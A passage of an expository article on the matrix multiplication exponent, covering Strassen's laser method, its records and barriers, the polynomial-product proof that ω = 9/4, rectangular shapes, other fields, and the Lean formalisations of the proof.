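Str_q = ⟨q,1,1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,q,1⟩.

It multiplies a column x₁, …, x_q by a number y₀ and also takes the dot product of the same column with y₁, …, y_q. Done separately, these two tasks take 2q multiplications. With an ε, q + 1 are enough:

- m₀ = (x₁ + … + x_q)·y₀
- m_i = x_i(y₀ + εy_i), for i = 1, …, q

As ε goes to 0, each m_i tends to x_i y₀. In the sum m₁ + … + m_q − m₀, all terms with y₀ cancel, and dividing by ε gives the exact dot product.

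For q = 3, take x = (2, 3, 5), y₀ = 4 and (y₁, y₂, y₃) = (1, 2, 1). The four products are 40, 8 + 2ε, 12 + 6ε and 20 + 5ε. As ε tends to 0, the last three tend to 8, 12 and 20, which are the entries of x multiplied by y₀. Subtracting 40 from the sum of the last three leaves 13ε, and dividing by ε gives the dot product, 13.

The dot product therefore takes only one more multiplication than the scaled column. To turn this saving into a bound on ω, we have to extract matrix products from the tensor.

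The two parts cannot merge when q > 1, because they would form ⟨q,1,2⟩, a column times a row of two numbers, which has border rank 2q, while Str_q has border rank only q + 1. The second tensor power contains the pair Fv and Fᵀw from the separation step, where the index that numbers the rows of the matrix in one product numbers the columns in the other. Coppersmith and Winograd called such indices "schizophrenic", and Li describes the later development of the laser method as a continued fight against this defect.

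### How the laser method extracts products

Strassen's solution was to give up merging and keep only products that have nothing in common. First, nest Str_q with the two versions obtained by rotating its legs. This costs at most (q + 1)³ multiplications. Each of the three factors offers a choice between two matrix products, so the result contains eight products. Label them by three indices i, j and k, each equal to 1 or 2. Product (i,j,k) uses

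- block (i,j) of the left inputs,
- block (j,k) of the right inputs,
- block (i,k) of the outputs.

This is the pattern of 2-by-2 matrix multiplication, except that each entry is a block of numbers and each of the eight multiplications is a smaller matrix product whose dimensions multiply to q³. These products do not combine into one large matrix product, because they use the entries of their shared blocks in different orders.

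We now keep only the products with i + j + k = 4, which are (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1). Any two of the indices determine the third, so no two of these products share a block in any leg. They form a direct sum, to which Schönhage's theorem applies.

To remove the other five, multiply the blocks by powers of ε such that product (i,j,k) receives the total exponent

(i + j + k − 4)².

Each term in the expansion of this square has at most two different indices, so we can distribute the terms over the blocks (i,j), (j,k) and (i,k). The exponent is zero for the three products we want and positive for the rest.

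The N-th power of the nest works in the same way, but with indices from 1 to 2^N. It contains 8^N products, each with dimensions that multiply to q^(3N). Choosing the most frequent value of i + j + k keeps 3·4^(N−1) of them. In Schönhage's theorem, a rectangular product ⟨n,m,p⟩ counts as (nmp)^(ω/3), so

3·4^(N−1)·q^(Nω) ≤ (q + 1)^(3N).

Taking N-th roots and letting N grow gives

4q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³.

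The best choice is q = 5, which gives 5^ω ≤ 54 and so ω < 2.48. For the same q, a single nest with its three products would give the weaker bound of 2.66.

### What it throws away

For N = 10, the laser method keeps 786,432 of 1,073,741,824 products, or about one in 1,365. Each block of left inputs appears in 2^N products, and the method keeps at most one of them. Matrix multiplication saves work by using the same input many times, so this selection loses some of the savings. According to Li, each nest would contribute a factor of 2^ω if the outer pattern counted as a genuine matrix product. After the selection, it contributes only 2², the number of independent multiplications in the limit. With ω = 9/4, the factor is 4 instead of about 4.76.

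The separation step recovers the difference, because each separated left matrix multiplies many vectors instead of one. In high tensor powers, the two parts of Str_q then contribute as much as a single matrix product whose dimensions multiply to 2q. Symmetrising gives

(2q)^ω ≤ (q + 1)³,

the inequality that Amanov and colleagues obtain from superadditivity. It has exactly the form that merging would have produced, with 2^ω in place of 4. The two analyses of the same tensor compare as follows:

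| q | Multiplications q + 1 | Laser method | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.755 | 2.377 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.524 | 2.3211 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.483 | 2.3219 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.478 | 2.334 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.522 | 2.401 |

An identity with four multiplications gives ω < 2.3212 when q = 3, which is lower than any bound obtained with the laser method. For polynomial products of fixed length, the formula with B(n) gives a bound this low only when the length reaches about 10,000.

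Li had formulated the missing statement in the spring of 2026 as a conjecture about partial direct sums, which he calls semidirect sums. He knew that it would imply a bound on ω below 2.322. The conjectured inequality held for all explicitly known spectral points, but attempts at a proof, computational experiments and consultations with AI models failed to settle it. Lemmas in OpenAI's preprints then proved the conjecture. Li considers these lemmas a more important conceptual advance than the bounds on ω.

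### The line of records

Without this step, progress depended on finding better tensors and losing less during the extraction. Coppersmith and Winograd improved both in 1990. Their tensor CW_q combines ⟨q,1,1⟩, ⟨1,q,1⟩ and ⟨1,1,q⟩ with three single multiplications. It takes one more multiplication than Str_q but has q + 3 more entries equal to 1.

The blocks of CW_q do not follow the pattern of a matrix product, so Coppersmith and Winograd generalised the extraction. They also replaced the powers of ε by a simpler operation, setting variables to zero. Polynomial multiplication shows how this works. Multiply two polynomials with five coefficients each, but set x₂ = y₂ = 0 and read only the outputs at positions 0, 2, 6 and 8. What remains is

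x₀y₀, x₁y₁, x₃y₃ and x₄y₄,

four independent multiplications. The set {0, 1, 3, 4} has this property because it contains no three equally spaced numbers: if i + j = 2k for members i, j and k, then all three are equal.

Scaling by ε would keep all five products x_i y_i. For longer polynomials the gap widens, since Klaus Roth proved in 1953 that sets without three equally spaced numbers make up a vanishing fraction of the first n integers as n grows. Felix Behrend had constructed such sets in 1946 that are large enough that the loss does not affect the exponent. Li shows that the two versions of the laser method are closely related, because applying Strassen's scaling to a high power and then keeping only variables with suitable weights produces sets of Behrend's size.

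Analysing CW_q directly gives ω < 2.388, and analysing its square gives 2.3755. The square gives a better bound because it allows a coarser grouping of the variables, in which some products merge, even though a tensor and its square have essentially the same high powers. For example, three of the square's products, with q², 1 and 1 multiplications, multiply the same single number by different right inputs, so together they form ⟨1,1,q²+2⟩. They can merge because all three treat their shared input in the same way.

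Later work pushed the gain further by analysing higher powers:

| Year | Work | Bound on ω | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | The laser method, applied to Str_q |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 | CW_q and its square |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.37369 | Fourth power |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | Eighth power |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 | Powers up to the 32nd |
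| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 | Smaller losses when zeroing out |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | Asymmetric hashing |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou | 2.371552 | Further refinement of asymmetric hashing |
| 2025 | Alman and five colleagues | 2.371339 | All three legs treated differently |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | A larger optimisation problem |

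Asymmetric hashing relaxed the requirement that the surviving products share no blocks. They can now share blocks in one leg, and a later step divides the contents of these blocks among them. This lowered the upper bound on the exponent by about 0.001. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist William Kuszmaul called it the biggest improvement in more than a decade. *New Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* (Vassilevska Williams, Xu and colleagues, 2023) built on the technique and also improved the bounds for rectangular matrices. The 2025 record came from dropping a remaining symmetry between two of the legs.

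By then, finding a better exponent had become a problem of numerical optimisation. Dupont and colleagues kept the theory of the 2025 record but increased the number of levels in its recursive analysis from three to four, which raised the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, then modified the optimisation code and brought the total reduction to 0.000162. Dupont and colleagues expected larger improvements to require "new mathematical ideas".

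*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* then imposed symmetries on the four-level problem, which left 212,820 parameters, and set one more record, 2.37115924. It is dated 6 October 2026, the same day that, according to Xie, OpenAI published the collection of manuscripts that includes its proof of 9/4.

Refinements of the laser method had lowered the exponent by 0.0043 from 1990 until that day, and applying superadditivity to Str₃ lowers it by another 0.05.

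### Barriers for a fixed tensor

In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved two barriers for the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors. *Multiply n x n matrices in n^{2.371338} time*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, gives them as 2.3725 for laser-method analyses of the tensors' powers and about 2.3078 for broad generalisations of the method. The first barrier applies to the recursive analysis in use at the time. Asymmetric hashing is not subject to it, which is why the records since 2023 lie below 2.3725. No laser-method record came near the second barrier.

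The separation step also avoids the second barrier, which Li attributes to the auxiliary polynomial product P(h,h). Earlier barriers of this kind apply to methods that fix the variables of a tensor and then delete or rescale them. The separation step also rescales variables, but it first nests the tensor with P(h,h). Computing P(h,h) takes few multiplications because it can be done by interpolation, which mixes all the coefficients. This small number can't be seen from the pattern of ones in the table of P(h,h).

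The irreversibility barrier, due to Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam, is more general and does apply. It uses two numbers for a tensor S:

- the asymptotic rank R, the number of multiplications needed per copy in high powers of S,
- the asymptotic subrank Q, the number of independent multiplications that one can extract per copy from high powers of S.

Q cannot exceed R. If it is smaller, turning multiplications into S and back again loses some of them, and S is irreversible. The irreversibility is the ratio

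irr(S) = log R / log Q.

Every bound on ω obtained from S is at least 2·irr(S). To see why, suppose that m copies of S yield the product of two n-by-n matrices. The selection i + j + k = ℓ, for a suitable ℓ, turns this matrix product into about ¾n² independent multiplications. S can supply at most Q^m of them, so n² is at most about Q^m. The m copies cost about R^m multiplications, and the resulting bound on ω is therefore

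m·log R / log n ≥ 2·log R / log Q.

A proof of ω = 2 from a single tensor would need R = Q.

For Str_q, the calculation shows that superadditivity already extracts everything available. Nest Str_q with its two rotated versions. One of Strassen's explicit spectral points, with p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 2/3, has the value (2q)^(2/3) on each of the three, so the nest yields at most (2q)² independent multiplications. If it costs (q + 1)³, no bound obtained from it can be better than

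2·log (q + 1)³ / log (2q)² = 3·log(q + 1) / log(2q),

which is exactly the bound in the last column of the first table. Unless the rotated versions cost less together than separately, going below 2.3211 requires a different tensor.

The Coppersmith–Winograd tensors leave more room for improvement. Li gives 2.16805 as the limit for the whole family, even with the separation step included. This is the limit for q = 1, and the limits for larger q are higher.

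For polynomial products, the barrier fades as the length grows. Since P(a,a) has border rank 2a − 1 and yields a independent multiplications, Amanov and colleagues obtain

irr(P(a,a)) ≤ log(2a − 1) / log a,

and the same estimate for the product of P(a,a) in all six leg orders. Twice this ratio is about 2.56 for a = 10, 2.20 for a = 1,000 and 2.10 for a = 1,000,000. Because the loss stays below a factor of two at any length, these values tend to 2, the exponent below which no bound can go anyway. From a length of about 250 onwards it is below 9/4, so irreversibility cannot explain why the proof stops there. A different barrier, specific to interpolation, concavity, tripling and separation, does.

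### The September preprint

OpenAI's bound of 2.258, from the preprint dated 24 September, combines the old tensor with the new extraction. Its main example is CW₁, the multiplication of two polynomials modulo t³:

- output 1: x₀y₀
- output t: x₀y₁ + x₁y₀
- output t²: x₀y₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₀

According to Li, Lemma 3.3 of the preprint essentially contains the separation step. The lemma sets variables to zero, as Coppersmith and Winograd did, whereas the October preprint scales them by powers of ε. Setting variables to zero retains fewer terms, but the difference vanishes in high powers, so both versions give the same inequality for partial direct sums.

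Another OpenAI manuscript of the same date, *Staggered extraction for exact matrix multiplication over every field*, uses the laser method alone. Li describes it as a technically involved, higher-order analysis that improves the previous bound only slightly.

CW₁ is a better starting point than P(2,2), although both have border rank three. Setting x₂ = y₂ = 0 in the formulas above leaves P(2,2), so CW₁ can yield every matrix product that P(2,2) can. We can compare the two by nmp, the product of the dimensions of the matrix product that each yields per copy. For P(2,2), concavity and tripling give an nmp of 10/3, which corresponds to the bound of 2.737. With three multiplications per copy, a bound of 2.258 corresponds to an nmp of about 4.30. The irreversibility barrier for CW₁ would allow at most 4.57.

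The step from 2.3712 to 2.258, which came before the polynomials grew longer, accounts for more than nine tenths of the total improvement. The October preprint lowered the bound by the remaining 0.008 by replacing CW₁ with the family P(a,b), for which concavity and tripling relate products of different lengths.

Without truncation, every product in the argument is again a polynomial product, possibly with its legs exchanged, and the same two identities apply at each length. Dropping the truncation is not an advantage in itself, because multiplication modulo t^(2a−1) has the same border rank as P(a,a) and contains it, just as CW₁ contains P(2,2).

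### Common steps and different choices

The proof keeps several parts of the laser method. Both take a high power of a tensor that takes few multiplications to compute, select terms by their composition, remove unwanted terms using exponents that are perfect squares, and convert independent matrix products into a bound on ω. Li describes the separation step as an "asymmetric" application of Strassen's laser method, in which the surviving terms may share blocks in one leg. Asymmetric hashing had used the same kind of selection since 2023, but without the auxiliary polynomial product. Li also criticises the preprints for poor attribution, and wrote his exposition partly to explain how their techniques relate to earlier work.

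The choice of what to keep has become much simpler. In the laser method, suppose that an extraction yields e^E independent products of matrices with side e^M, at a cost of e^C multiplications. Schönhage's theorem then gives

ω ≤ (C − E)/M.

For Str_q, the numbers are E = ln 4, M = ln q and C = 3 ln(q + 1), so the only choice left is q. The latest records use the eighth power of CW₅, where C = 8 ln 7 and both E and M depend on probability distributions that specify how often each kind of block occurs at every level of the recursion.

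The choice of these distributions has to balance several effects. Keeping more products raises E but may make them smaller, which lowers M. At each stage, the leg that retains the fewest terms limits E, so improving only the other two does not raise it. Zeroing out cannot distinguish compositions that look alike in each leg separately, so the extraction has to discard some wanted terms to remove the unwanted ones. The resulting penalty is the difference between the largest entropy compatible with the frequencies in the three legs and the entropy of the chosen distribution.

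No formula for the best distributions is known, but any admissible choice gives a valid bound, so the computer search does not have to find the optimum. Dupont and colleagues round their numerical solution to fractions and recompute the bound in exact arithmetic, rounding every logarithm in the direction that keeps the bound valid.

In the proof of 9/4, superadditivity handles the choice of composition, and concavity and tripling reduce the rest to a one-page growth estimate. Strassen's duality theorem is convenient here but not essential. Li also derives 9/4 from his catalytic value, a variant of the "value" that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced in 1990 and that all later laser-method analyses used.

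## What the same construction gives for rectangular matrices

For real numbers a, b, c ≥ 0, let ω(a,b,c) be the exponent, defined in the same way as ω, for multiplying an n^a-by-n^b matrix by an n^b-by-n^c matrix, so that ω = ω(1,1,1). We round up sides that are not whole numbers. Since permuting the legs of a tensor does not change its rank, the order of a, b and c does not matter, and we can assume a ≥ b ≥ c. The largest of the three matrices involved then has n^(a+b) entries, so ω(a,b,c) ≥ a + b. The school method gives ω(a,b,c) ≤ a + b + c.

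Fast square multiplication already improves on the school method. To multiply an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix, we can cut each into n square blocks of side n. We then multiply every block of the first matrix by every block of the second, which makes n² block products of about n^(9/4) operations each, or n^4.25 in total. The output has only n⁴ entries. The polynomial construction closes this gap if we do not symmetrise the tensors, because symmetrising would remove the distinction between the short and long sides.

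### Giving the legs unequal weights

A spectral point φ with exponents p₁, p₂ and p₃ has the value n^(ap₂ + bp₃ + cp₁) on the tensor of this product. By a rectangular version of Strassen's duality theorem, ω(a,b,c) is the largest value of

a·p₂ + b·p₃ + c·p₁

at any spectral point. The square bound p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 9/4 is not enough to control this expression. It allows the triple (1/4, 1, 1), for example, which gives 2 + 2 + 1/4 = 4.25 for the shape (2,2,1), the same as cutting into squares. To do better, we have to rule out such lopsided triples.

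The proof for square matrices tracks the values of P(n,n) in all six leg orders as n grows. Amanov and colleagues generalise it by giving the legs positive integer weights x₁, x₂ and x₃ with sum S. For each leg order, let i and j be the legs that hold the two polynomials and k the remaining leg. The polynomials now have lengths nx_i and nx_j, and we raise the value of their product to the power x_k. Let G_n be the product of the six results.

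To estimate the growth of G_n, we again pair the leg orders in which the polynomial on leg i stays fixed while the other gets longer. Let g and h be the two values in a pair, each raised to the power 1/p_i. For large n, one step works as follows:

1. The polynomial on leg j gains x_j coefficients in the first leg order, and the one on leg k gains x_k coefficients in the second.
2. By concavity and tripling, each new coefficient adds at least some amount λ to g or h, where g + h is at most about λnS.
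3. So g grows by a fraction of at least x_jλ/g, and h by at least x_kλ/h. They enter G_n with the powers x_k and x_j, so their combined contribution is at least x_j x_k λ(1/g + 1/h).
4. Since 1/g + 1/h ≥ 4/(g + h), this is at least about 4x_j x_k/(nS).

Converting g and h back into values of φ multiplies the contribution by p_i. Each pair contributes twice, because both polynomials get longer. Adding up the three pairs, we find that G_n grows at least like n^(8B/S), where

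B = p₁x₂x₃ + p₂x₁x₃ + p₃x₁x₂.

Interpolation limits each of the six values to less than nS. Their powers add up to 2S, so G_n is at most (nS)^(2S). Comparing the two growth rates gives 8B/S ≤ 2S, or

4(p₁x₂x₃ + p₂x₁x₃ + p₃x₁x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

By scaling and continuity, this quadratic inequality holds for all nonnegative real weights. Equal weights give 4(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ≤ 9, which is the square bound. The weights (2, 1, 1) give

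p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃ ≤ 4.

This rules out (1/4, 1, 1) and proves ω(2,2,1) ≤ 4. An n²-by-n matrix can therefore be multiplied by an n-by-n² matrix in about n⁴ operations, which is about the minimum possible because the output has n⁴ entries. Each entry is a dot product of length n, but the average number of operations per entry grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

### The bound for every shape

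For a general shape with c > 0, we choose the weights (ab, bc, ca). The left side of the quadratic inequality then becomes 4abc(ap₂ + bp₃ + cp₁), which contains exactly the expression we want to bound. The full result for a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ 0 is

- ω(a,b,c) = a + b if c(a + b) ≤ ab,
- ω(a,b,c) ≤ (ab + bc + ca)²/(4abc) if c(a + b) > ab.

Przemysław Uznański first proved these bounds, over fields of characteristic zero such as the complex numbers. Amanov and colleagues, who extended them to every field, report that he released the bound for ω(1,k,1) on 7 October 2026 and the one for all shapes on 11 October. Uznański states that OpenAI's Codex produced the note, including its proofs and text, and that he takes responsibility for the contents but no credit.

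The formula in the second case exceeds a + b by

(c(a + b) − ab)²/(4abc).

This excess shrinks to zero as c falls to ab/(a + b). Below that point the formula rises again, even though the problem gets smaller. For a = b = 1, it gives an exponent of 2 at c = 1/2 but 2.25 at c = 1/4. We can avoid this by padding the shortest side with zeros until c = ab/(a + b). The algorithm then uses about n^(a+b) operations, and no algorithm can achieve a smaller exponent. This is the first case of the theorem.

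When a, b and c are all positive, the condition for the first case is equivalent to 1/c ≥ 1/a + 1/b. The shape (6,3,2) satisfies it with equality, because 1/2 = 1/6 + 1/3. Its exponent is therefore 9, while the school method gives 11.

### Three angles

Uznański's own proof leads to a different form of the constraint:

arccos √p₁ + arccos √p₂ + arccos √p₃ ≥ 90°.

For exponents between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the quadratic inequality for all weights. It makes it easier to see which spectral points could force a large exponent. The table lists the triples that attain the maximum for three shapes, in the order p₂, p₃, p₁ to match a, b, c:

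| Shape (a,b,c) | p₂, p₃, p₁ | Angles | Bound on ω(a,b,c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 30°, 30°, 30° | 9/4 |
| (2,1,1) | 15/16, 5/8, 5/8 | 14.48°, 37.76°, 37.76° | 25/8 |
| (2,2,1) | 1, 1, 0 | 0°, 0°, 90° | 4 |

As the shortest side shrinks relative to the others, its exponent in the critical triple falls to 0. The triple in the last row corresponds to a flattening rank, so the bound there is exact.

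To derive the angle condition, Uznański first shows that P(mr,ms) yields m independent copies of P(r,s) over the complex numbers. This makes it possible to rescale the lengths and treat them as real numbers. With one length fixed at 1, each value raised to the power 1/p_i is a concave function of the other length s, and for large s it approaches a straight line L(s + d). Tripling forces the two lines in a pair to have the same slope L and their offsets d to sum to at most 1. These constraints on the six offsets of the three pairs imply the angle condition.

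Amanov and colleagues show that no combination of interpolation, concavity, tripling and separation can give a better bound for any shape. For each shape in the second case, they construct a measure of formal combinations of polynomial products. This measure has the critical exponents and satisfies every inequality that the four steps imply. For (2,1,1), these exponents are the ones in the table, so the four steps cannot prove a bound below 25/8.

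### Varying one side

Most applications involve an n-by-n^k matrix times an n^k-by-n matrix. For this shape, the theorem gives

- ω(1,k,1) = 2 for 0 ≤ k ≤ 1/2,
- ω(1,k,1) ≤ 1 + k + 1/(4k) for k ≥ 1/2.

The following table compares these bounds with the exponents that follow from cutting the matrices into squares, and with the lower bound from counting entries:

| k | Counting entries | Theorem | Cutting into squares |
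|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.125 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.0167 | 2.15 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.1125 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.6667 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.125 | 3.25 |

The largest k for which ω(1,k,1) = 2 is often called the dual exponent, α. It measures how long the inner side can be before the product takes noticeably more operations than writing down its n² entries. The laser method gave α > 0.321334, and OpenAI's September preprint raised the lower bound to 0.465 over the complex numbers. The new bound is α ≥ 1/2. For n = 1,000,000, these three bounds correspond to inner sides of about 85, 617 and 1,000.

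For k ≥ 1, each input has n^(1+k) entries, and the exponent in the new bound exceeds 1 + k by 1/(4k). At k = 2, the new bound is 25/8 = 3.125, while the best laser-method bound was 3.250035. Christandl, Le Gall and colleagues (2020) proved in *Barriers for rectangular matrix multiplication* that the method behind the fastest rectangular algorithms of the time could never reach the exponent 1 + k for such products. The polynomial construction does not reach it either, but the gap of 1/(4k) tends to zero as k grows.

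### Faster algorithms for other problems

Sparse matrices show why the threshold matters. Suppose two n-by-n matrices A and B have at most m nonzero entries each. Their product is the sum, over all inner indices, of a column of A times a row of B. If the column has s nonzero entries and the row has t, computing their product directly takes st multiplications. We can sort the indices by this cost and split them into two groups:

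1. The √n most expensive indices form an n-by-√n matrix and a √n-by-n matrix. Their product takes about n² operations by the new bound.
2. We handle the remaining indices directly, which takes at most m²/√n multiplications.

If m ≤ n^1.25, the second part also takes at most n² multiplications. The whole product then takes about n² operations, even though each matrix may have many more than n nonzero entries.

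Uznański also applies the bound to finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a directed graph whose edges all have length 1. An algorithm that Uri Zwick published in 2002 takes about n^(2+k) operations if ω(1,k,1) ≤ 1 + 2k. Setting k = 1/2 satisfies this condition and gives n^2.5. Combining the bounds for other k with a separate improvement by Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowers the exponent to 2.4999.

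### From upper bounds to exact exponents

The November theorem that ω = 9/4 also limits the rectangular exponents from below. As before, nesting the product of shape (1,k,1) with its two rotated versions gives a square product, here of side n^(2+k), for the cube of the cost. Therefore

3·ω(1,k,1) ≥ (9/4)(2 + k).

For k = 0.8, the bounds place ω(1,k,1) between 2.1 and 2.1125. The lower bound exceeds 2 when k > 2/3, so α lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

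OpenAI's November release goes beyond this argument. Maier reports that its Lean formalisation also covers "related exact statements for rectangular matrix shapes", and that the corollaries determine exponents for products with one short dimension.

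## Number systems and machine-checked proofs

OpenAI's October theorem counts exact operations on complex numbers, each at unit cost. A computer cannot carry out such operations in general, because a complex number can have infinitely many digits. Later work extended the bound to other number systems:

| Work (2026) | Numbers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 October | Complex numbers | Exact arithmetic operations |
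| Lü, 9 October | Every algebraically closed field | Exact arithmetic operations |
| Amanov and colleagues, 22 October | Every field | Multiplications |
| Pass, 30 October | Integers | Integer operations and bit operations |
| Li, November | Every field, and identities with integer coefficients | Multiplications |
| OpenAI, 24 November | Every field, with a matching lower bound | Multiplications and divisions |

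### How the exponent depends on the field

According to Li, Schönhage proved in 1981 that ω depends only on the characteristic of the field. The rational, real and complex numbers all have characteristic zero, so they have the same exponent.

To see why, take an identity of fixed size with complex coefficients. The coefficients only have to solve a finite system of polynomial equations with integer coefficients. If such a system has a complex solution, it also has one in algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. Suppose, for example, that the solution consists of numbers a + b√2 with rational a and b. The product of two such numbers is

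(a + b√2)(c + d√2) = (ac + 2bd) + (ad + bc)√2,

which takes three rational multiplications by Karatsuba's scheme. In general, the algebraic numbers we need correspond to polynomials with some fixed number m of coefficients, and multiplying two of them takes 2m − 1 rational multiplications. We can nest the identity many times before making this replacement. The factor 2m − 1 then occurs only once and does not affect the exponent.

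The October theorem therefore already implied ω ≤ 9/4 over the rational numbers, but not over fields of positive characteristic. An identity with rational coefficients also works modulo a prime p if p does not divide any of its denominators, so each identity works modulo all but finitely many primes. But getting closer to 9/4 requires new identities, whose denominators may be divisible by other primes, so this argument does not prove the bound for any particular p.

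Lü closed this gap by checking the proof in every characteristic. The final part of OpenAI's argument, which converts inequalities for spectral points into a bound on ω, needed no change because it compares real numbers regardless of the field. Schönhage's theorem extends Lü's result from algebraically closed fields to all fields. Amanov and colleagues proved the bound for all fields directly.

### Identities with integer coefficients

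Strassen's seven-product scheme uses only the coefficients 0, 1 and −1, so it works over every field and over the integers, where division is not always possible. Li notes that, with sufficient care, the proof of 9/4 also yields identities with integer coefficients. Concavity and tripling need only the coefficients 1 and −1, apart from powers of ε. Interpolation normally requires division, but evaluating at powers of ε avoids this, as in the scheme for P(2,3) that returns (ε + ε²)·fg. A single identity with integer coefficients works in every characteristic, so this result is stronger than a separate bound for each field.

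Pass's integer algorithm has to divide by a fixed integer Δ at every level, because its identity gives Δ·AB instead of AB. Modulo a prime that divides Δ, Δ is zero, so the output is always zero and the division is impossible.

We can still use the algorithm to multiply matrices modulo such a prime. We treat the entries as integers from 0 to p − 1, compute the integer product and reduce it modulo p at the end. But this doesn't count as an algorithm over the field with p elements under the definition of ω, because its intermediate steps use numbers outside that field.

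### The cost in bits

Counting integer operations can be misleading if the integers are allowed to become very long. For example,

3002 × 4005 = 12,023,010

contains all three coefficients of (2 + 3t)(5 + 4t) = 10 + 23t + 12t², separated by zeros. With long enough integers, a single multiplication can compute an entire matrix product. If division with remainder is also available, packing the inputs and unpacking the results takes about n² further operations. In a model that charges one unit for every operation on integers of any length, the exponent would therefore be 2.

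Pass rules out this kind of shortcut by showing that all integers in the algorithm have O(B + log n) bits if the input entries have B bits. The total cost is therefore

O(n^(9/4+γ) · M(B + log n)) bit operations,

where M(b) is the cost of multiplying two b-bit integers.

Entries also grow slowly in Strassen's scheme, where each encoding adds or subtracts at most two blocks and so adds at most one bit. For matrices of side 1,024 with 32-bit entries, ten levels produce factors of at most 42 bits and products of at most 84 bits. The entries of the result can themselves have 74 bits. Pass's identities also add a constant number of bits per level, but that constant is much larger.

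### Untwisting shared products

Li's exposition also reformulates the separation step as a statement that he calls the untwisting lemma. Let Y be a partial direct sum of q products that share their left input. Suppose that each of them becomes the same tensor T after invertible linear changes of its inputs and outputs, which may also change the shared input. Then

T ⊗ ⟨1,1,q⟩ ≲ Y.

If none of the changes affected the shared input, Y would be q copies of T with a common left input, and the two sides would be equal. The lemma shows that conflicting changes to the shared input add no overhead in the limit, because the overhead of the separation step disappears in high tensor powers.

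The lemma also answers a question about weighted matrix products, in which each term a_ij·b_jk of the output c_ik has its own nonzero coefficient t_ijk. For 2-by-2 matrices, changing one sign gives the example

- c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁
- c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
- c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁
- c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ − a₂₂b₂₂

Rescaling the inputs and outputs cannot remove the minus sign unless 1 = −1 in the field. The product of the four coefficients for which i + j + k is even, divided by the product of the other four, is 1 for ordinary matrix multiplication and −1 here. Rescaling an input or output does not change this ratio, because each occurs in one term where i + j + k is even and one where it is odd.

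Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans studied such products in 2013. Let ω_s be the exponent when one may choose the nonzero weights freely for each matrix size. Ordinary multiplication is one of the choices, so ω_s ≤ ω. Cohn and Umans proved that ω ≤ (3ω_s − 2)/2, so a method with ω_s = 2.2, for instance, would have given only ω ≤ 2.3.

Li proves that the two exponents are equal. For a fixed inner index j, the terms form the product of a column and a row, and dividing each output c_ik by t_ijk removes the weights. Different values of j require different divisors for the same output. In the example, c₂₂ must change sign for j = 2 but not for j = 1. The untwisting lemma allows these different divisors, with the output as the shared leg.

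Some weights may be zero. Li shows that the terms with nonzero weight give at least as good a bound on ω as an ordinary matrix product ⟨n,m,p⟩ with nmp equal to the number of those terms. For example, multiplying two upper triangular 3-by-3 matrices involves 10 of the usual 27 terms, so it counts as a product with nmp = 10.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the proof assistant, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. OpenAI's October formalisation defines ω over the complex numbers using straight-line programs, which are fixed lists of arithmetic instructions without loops or branches. For the entry c₁₂ in Strassen's scheme, such a program is

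1. u₁ = b₁₂ − b₂₂
2. u₂ = a₁₁·u₁
3. u₃ = a₁₁ + a₁₂
4. u₄ = u₃·b₂₂
5. u₅ = u₂ + u₄

It has five operations. The school method needs only three for this entry, but Strassen's scheme reuses u₂ and u₄ for other entries.

Pass puts OpenAI's development at about 20,700 lines, a substantial amount of it general-purpose. Aristotle, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, formalised Pass's own proof in about 3,600 lines in a single run. The formalised theorem is that for every γ > 0 and every matrix size n, a correct program multiplies rational n-by-n matrices with O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations. The count covers all operations in the encodings and decodings, including additions. The programs use only rational constants, which a computer can represent exactly, whereas OpenAI's theorem allows arbitrary complex constants.

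The November formalisation proves that ω = 9/4 over every field. Maier describes its programs as lists of additions, subtractions and multiplications that may also use constants, where each operation counts as one unit. Each output must equal the corresponding entry of AB as a polynomial in the inputs, which is stricter than having the right value for every input. For example, a²b and ab always have the same value over the field with two elements, but they are different polynomials. This requirement strengthens the upper bound, but it also means that the formal lower bound does not cover programs that give the right values without satisfying the polynomial identity.

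The formal programs also cannot divide, although the manuscript's lower bound allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that this makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields. His method replaces quotients by power series such as

c/(1 − u) = c + cu + cu² + ….

The entries of AB have degree 2 in the inputs, so we can expand each division as a series and ignore all terms of higher degree. Each division then becomes a fixed number of additions and multiplications. Over an infinite field, we can always choose a starting point for the series at which no divisor is zero. The formal theorem leaves out the manuscript's explicit lower bound for each matrix size.

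### Comparing the formal statement with the theorem

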